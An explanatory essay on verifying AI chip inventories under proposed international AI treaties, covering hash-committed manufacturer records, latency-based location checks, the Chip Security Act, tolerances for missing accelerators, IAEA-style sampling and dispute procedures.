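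In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes that the company protect these records now. TSMC would run each identifier through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. It would then hash the fingerprints in pairs and repeat this with the results until one fingerprint remained. TSMC would publish only that final fingerprint, and a new one whenever it added a batch. Changing a single record would change the final fingerprint, so nobody could secretly delete a chip's record later. To prove that a chip was on a list of 20 million, TSMC would need to reveal only about 25 fingerprints and could keep the rest of the list secret.

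The proposal would cost little, and it would work best if TSMC acted before any dispute, when it had less reason to falsify the list. But a fingerprint would prove only that the records had not changed since the fingerprint was published. It could not show whether they were originally complete or where any chip went. Huawei's accelerators would need a separate list, because Chinese factories now make many of them. The assumption that TSMC has kept suitable records is a reasonable inference from industry practice.

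Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of locations to follow chips after they leave the factory, and six include tracking of production. They consider tracking new chips feasible because so few companies can make the parts, which also makes it much easier than finding old chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

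### Location checks and the American bills

The reliability of a register depends on how well the location of each chip can be checked. One method is to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds cannot be more than 400 km away. From Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay a reply, so a chip in Shanghai cannot pass for one in Malaysia unless somebody copies the secret key that identifies it. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, in a crate, broken or disconnected.

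The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for exported chips. The bill offers a choice of methods, including inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements.

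Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in the commentary *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits, not random ones, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The objection to periodic audits is sound, because a company that knows the date can move chips between sites or borrow some for the day. The smugglers with copied serial numbers did something similar.

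The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The Act would give the United States some knowledge of where exported chips are, but it would not cover chips that American companies keep at home. It therefore could not supply an opening stock for the country, which has more accelerators than any other.

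## Tolerances and dispute rules for missing accelerators

Even with registers and location checks, some accelerators would go missing because of smuggling, repairs and bad paperwork. Treaty parties would have to decide how many missing accelerators should set off an investigation. For plutonium, the threshold is 8 kg, which might be enough for a bomb. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent number for accelerators, and the right one depends on what the treaty forbids.

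### How many chips would matter

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any training above 10²². Scher and colleagues set the limit on unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s because a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The rule would affect few hobbyists because most could not afford 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect clusters this small to be hard to find and think the limit may have to fall to 8.

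Larger clusters reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations sooner. One H100 running at half its maximum speed would take about 11,700 days, a hundred would take 117 days, and 10,000 would take just over a day. The danger from missing chips therefore depends on their number multiplied by the time they can run before anybody finds them.

A state that moved 130 H100s to a secret site just after one of the 90-day register updates in MIRI's draft could finish a banned training run before the next update. That makes 130 the closest equivalent to a significant quantity under the draft's rules, although Scher and colleagues do not calculate this figure.

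Other proposals lead to very different numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits: MIRI's draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits on processing speed into H100s, counting each H100 as about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

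| Proposal | Clusters that need monitoring or a licence | Clusters banned outright | Training runs banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Above 16 H100s | No limit | Above 10²⁴ operations |
| *Building the Pause Button* | No figure | No figure | Above 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above about 100 | Above about 10,000 | Above 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above about 1,000 | Above about 100,000 | Above 10²⁷ |

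If the ban began at 10²⁷ operations, a state would need 130,000 missing H100s to finish a banned run in 90 days, a thousand times as many as under MIRI's draft. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on what to ban before they could set a tolerance for missing chips.

### Why the number keeps falling

The figure for plutonium has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI algorithms do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 H100s would be as useful after one year as 48 are today. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

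The same trend affects the looser proposals. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations today, which would take 130,000 H100s 90 days. A year later 43,000 H100s would be enough, and two years later about 14,000. After roughly two years and four months the number would drop below 10,000, which is about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection of sites to become unreliable.

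Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of ordinary progress. A committee that reviewed the limit once a year could find that it had been far too high for months.

MIRI's draft treaty bans research that would make training much more efficient. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body immediately lower the limits for 30 days, after which the governing council must approve the change. The research ban is the weaker measure, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can improve an algorithm and leave little for inspectors to find. Existing law is less flexible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with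 no formula for adjusting it.

### What outsiders can find

A tolerance is useful only if someone can tell when a state has exceeded it. Inspectors can check registered chips by counting them at declared sites, but to find undeclared chips, they have to find the building where the chips are kept.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly on one open-source program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot show that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

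Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw steady power at that smaller scale, and a state could generate its own electricity and leave no record with a utility. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Even a 1 per cent error rate would flag 100 of 10,000 innocent sites, while MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

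Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about finding small sites because their approach does not rely on satellites. They expect authorities to locate clusters above 1,000 H100s within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days, using sales records, interviews and inspections. They allow two years for clusters of 16. These timelines seem plausible for a government searching its own territory for chips that companies have failed to report. They are much less plausible if the government is hiding the chips, because the inspectors would then depend on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers.

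A state might also spread its chips among many small sites. MIRI's draft forbids this and tries to make it impractical by counting chips with fast connections as one cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, conservatively assumes that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a state could assemble the equivalent of a 10,000-chip cluster from 625 rooms with 16 H100s each, and satellites would not detect any of them.

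### Why a percentage does not work

If a state holds 5 million H100-class chips and the treaty lets it leave 1 per cent unexplained, it could lose track of 50,000 chips without being questioned. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, and 10²⁷ in about eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a site in this size range if a state were actively hiding it. A percentage rule fails for the same reason at a large reprocessing plant, where 1 per cent of a year's plutonium is enough for several bombs.

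Measurement error limits how precisely a plutonium plant can account for its material, but chips can be counted, so a percentage tolerance for them would mostly excuse poor records. The state in the example would need a tolerance of 0.2 per cent to keep the unexplained chips below 10,000, and 0.0026 per cent, or about one chip in 38,000, to keep them below 130.

Few companies could meet that standard for chips they bought years ago. Companies could come much closer with chips that inspectors had tracked from the factory, because each chip would already be on the register.

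### Random checks at a declared site

Inspectors can test a register without reading every identifier. They can use the IAEA's sampling formula for cans of nuclear material, with N now the number of chips a site declares, D the number missing and β the acceptable chance of missing them all:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

If D of N chips are missing, each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping a sample of n chips. The loss goes unnoticed only if all D escape, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. The agency's statisticians Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that this formula approximates an exact one. The approximation tends to call for slightly more checks than necessary.

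For a site that declares 100,000 chips, with β set at 5 per cent, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Missing chips | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 130 | about 2,300 | 2.3% |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 17% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

If reading an identifier took one minute, an inspector could in five hours check the 300 chips needed for a tolerance of 1,000. Lowering the tolerance to 16 chips would require checking 17,000, or 57 times as many, which would take 12 days without a break.

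Pooling sites reduces the number of checks inspectors need. Suppose a state had taken 10,000 chips, 200 from each of 50 sites holding 100,000 chips. Inspectors who wanted a 95 per cent chance of catching the loss at every site would need about 74,000 checks. If they drew one sample from the whole list of 5 million chips, they would need only about 1,500 for the same chance of detecting that chips were missing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests the same approach for a related problem, in which inspectors sample chips for traces of a forbidden training run. An international inspectorate could treat all chip owners as one large owner. However, inspectors could not tell from a pooled sample whether one site or fifty had lost chips.

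The formula also assumes that an honest site has no missing chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were away for repair, a sample of 300 would include three of them on average, and inspectors would find at least one missing 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors should therefore ask for the repair slip before suspecting theft.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that officials choose serial numbers at random from American chips sold abroad and require the buyers to send those chips back at short notice. A buyer who failed to return a chip would face further investigation or an inspection, not an automatic finding of guilt. The Commerce Department could lend replacements from a reserve while it examined the originals. Because officials would have the chip itself, smugglers could not fool them by copying its serial number onto another machine, but the method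 is expensive. At 2025 prices, 300 H100s cost about $9 million and 17,000 cost about $530 million. Return requests could expose a large diversion but would be a poor way to find one of 16 chips.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random timing and short notice for inspections, which would make it harder to borrow chips for the day of a check. Neither precaution would help inspectors find chips that a state left off the register, because they can only sample identifiers from that register.

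### Thirty-six hours and five days

When one government suspects another, MIRI's draft requires the suspected government to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for this. Scher and colleagues halved the time because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

Five days would not have been enough for any of the larger nuclear inquiries. The operators of the Tokai fuel plant took more than two years after the public disclosure to recover the powder from their gloveboxes, and the IAEA needed about two years to be satisfied with South Africa's account of its uranium. Those inquiries took so long because workers had to dismantle equipment or inspectors had to reconstruct years of production from old records. Missing chips would usually be easier to trace. Within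 five days a government could probably reread the identifiers at its largest sites, ask manufacturers which chips they had taken back, and collect shipping papers for chips in transit.

The deadline is too short for a government to trace a batch of chips through a chain of resellers or sort through the remains of a burnt data centre. In Libya, accounting for ten drums of uranium took ten days, even though they turned out to be close to where they belonged. The deadline is reasonable for a first answer that lists the missing identifiers and what the government has done to find them, but it would be unfair if the other side could treat an incomplete answer as a violation. The draft does not specify what an adequate clarification would contain.

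A single deadline for explaining missing chips would also suit few cases, because a larger gap allows a banned training run to finish sooner. In five days, about 2,300 H100s could complete the training run that MIRI proposes banning. With 50,000 missing chips, the run could finish before the suspected government had acknowledged the complaint. With 100 missing, the government could search for three months and still report before the run finished.

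A complaining government that is not satisfied with the answer can go to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Blocking is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where three-quarters of the Council must vote to stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly compensates by having the United States and China run their own verification efforts with full access to the technical body's data, but neither could enter a site that the other had closed.

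The draft also allows a party to act without the Council if it has credible evidence that another country is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. As a last resort, the party may sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

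The draft does not define credible evidence or specify whether an unexplained gap in a chip account would count. That omission is dangerous. In 2003, governments went to war with Iraq partly because they treated missing paperwork as a sign that it had chemical weapons. A treaty that permits military action should state that a gap alone never justifies it.

### Secrets and targets

A government that has to explain its missing chips must reveal something about the chips it still has. Daley considers this the central difficulty in verifying limits on AI. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. A monitor would want to know how many chips each site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do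 secret work. Even a series of bland reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a government would have to consider what future AI systems could learn from stored data.

These fears drive the cycle of restricted access, doubt and new demands for access that Daley describes. Better monitoring technology can speed up this cycle, because the tools that detect cheating also work well for spying.

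The argument draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to see and have no civilian use. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or weapons, and inspecting it could reveal a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between these cases, since they are large and easy to see but do civilian and military work on the same machines.

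Counting chips should reveal less than monitoring what they compute, so the cycle ought to be weaker for accelerator accounting than in Daley's example. MIRI's draft would still require a register of the location, type, quantity and interconnection of chips in every sizeable cluster, and governments would have to announce each transfer 14 days ahead. The draft would also gather chips into fewer sites, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily, which would make the register a list of targets. Iran has refused inspections while under threat of attack, and a country that feared strikes on its data centres would have a similar reason to leave some of them off the register.

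Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that inspectors learn whether the inspected government is complying and little else, and so that the government can check what information they kept. Two governments should also agree on which ways of cheating are realistic before they negotiate, have independent teams test the detection methods, and publish the error ranges. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close.

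The fingerprint method suggested for TSMC's records could provide part of this remedy, although neither Daley nor the MIRI draft proposes it. A government would commit itself to a complete register by publishing one fingerprint of the whole list. Inspectors would draw entry numbers at random, and the government would reveal only those entries, with proof that they came from the committed list. If inspectors sampled 300 of a site's 100,000 entries, the other 99.7 per cent would stay secret.

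### Using several kinds of evidence

IAEA analysts evaluate a country by comparing what it has reported, what inspectors have found and what other sources reveal, rather than relying on a single number. The agency calls this state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses for this work and whether each could apply to AI.

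One is a database of public information, which the agency updates twice a day with news, trade notices, scientific articles and social media posts. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. The hardware inventory report, the closest equivalent to a nuclear inventory listing, gets a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

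Comparing sources in this way would help most with discrepancies that counting chips cannot resolve. Suppose a country cannot find 3,500 chips and says a bankrupt cloud company sold them without keeping records. If the explanation is true, the company's insolvency papers should list the chips, some should turn up for sale online, and no building nearby should have started drawing several extra megawatts. If the government were hiding the chips, it would have to fake the sales and conceal the electricity use. No single piece of evidence would be conclusive, but inspectors would depend less on a fixed tolerance.

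The tools Krawec considers easiest to copy rely on public information, while the one that would establish how many chips a country should have is the hardest to copy. This is a weakness because the IAEA compares its outside evidence with a declaration. Without a declaration, a database of news reports can raise suspicions but cannot show that a particular chip is missing.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

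No treaty on chips is under negotiation, but the United States and China now have somewhere to raise a concern. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which set the next exchange for November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue.

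The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress that the two governments need to form a habit of talking before an emergency happens.

The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident or mention chips or declarations. A private channel could still be useful for chip accounting. The American and Soviet commission in Geneva privately settled the delay in dismantling Soviet missile launchers, but it had agreed limits to work from. Until the United States and China declare their chips to each other, neither can point to a gap in the other's account. They could use the channel to warn each other about a suspicious data centre, but not to ask about 3,500 missing identifiers.

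### An agreed residue and honest loss

Published proposals cover the detection of violations in much more detail than the handling of unexplained gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten leave dispute resolution and the response to violations for later work. Daley asks for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a loss of market access, but does not specify which findings would trigger them. MIRI's draft lists what the Council can do to a violator, including taking away its hardware, but does not cover a country that has innocently lost some. The draft's rule that a broken chip counts as working until somebody certifies its destruction is sound, but it gives a country no way to remove chips from its inventory after a fire or a theft.

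The suggestions in the rest of this section adapt nuclear and chemical practice. They come from none of these proposals, and nobody has tested them on chips.

One option is to treat old and new chips differently. A country's opening declaration will contain errors that no search can remove, so the treaty should set in advance how large an unexplained discrepancy is acceptable. The Security Council never did this for Iraq. For the country with 5 million chips, 10,000 would be defensible, because outsiders could hope to find a hidden site of about that size. It would still be a real concession, because 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Governments that consider that much computation dangerous could not accept this tolerance, and would have to rely on informers and intelligence to search for the unexplained chips. For chips that enter the register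 after the treaty takes effect, there should be no tolerance, and the owner should have to explain every missing identifier.

A state could account for a missing chip without finding it. The standard nuclear agreement requires a special report when a state may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, and a chip treaty could require the same. A government that reported a loss before anyone asked, with the chips' identifiers and evidence such as a police file, would face extra checks but no finding of violation. To discourage false reports, the treaty could also require it to surrender an equal number of working chips. Losing 500 H100s and surrendering 500 more would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. A careless company would notice that cost, but it would not deter a determined government.

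The identifiers of missing chips would go on a shared list for manufacturers, repair shops and cloud companies to check. If a missing chip turned up for repair in another country, inspectors would reopen the case and ask how it got there. These checks would miss chips that stayed switched off, or that ran at a secret site and never needed service.

Entries on the list of missing chips should never expire. Inspectors in Iraq could discount old sarin because it decays, but a missing chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If a country lost 10,000 H100s and 9 per cent of them failed each year, about 7,500 would still work after three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those 7,500 could then do what about 200,000 H100s can do now.

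Deadlines could also depend on the size of the gap. A government missing 10,000 chips might have a day to open its sites, while one missing 100 might have 90 days to search. Only a refusal of access would send the matter straight to the Council. The largest gaps would remain a problem under any timetable. With 50,000 chips missing, a run banned by MIRI's limit would take less time than a flight from Washington to Beijing. Enforcing a limit that strict requires continuous monitoring, because a dispute process can only establish afterwards what happened.
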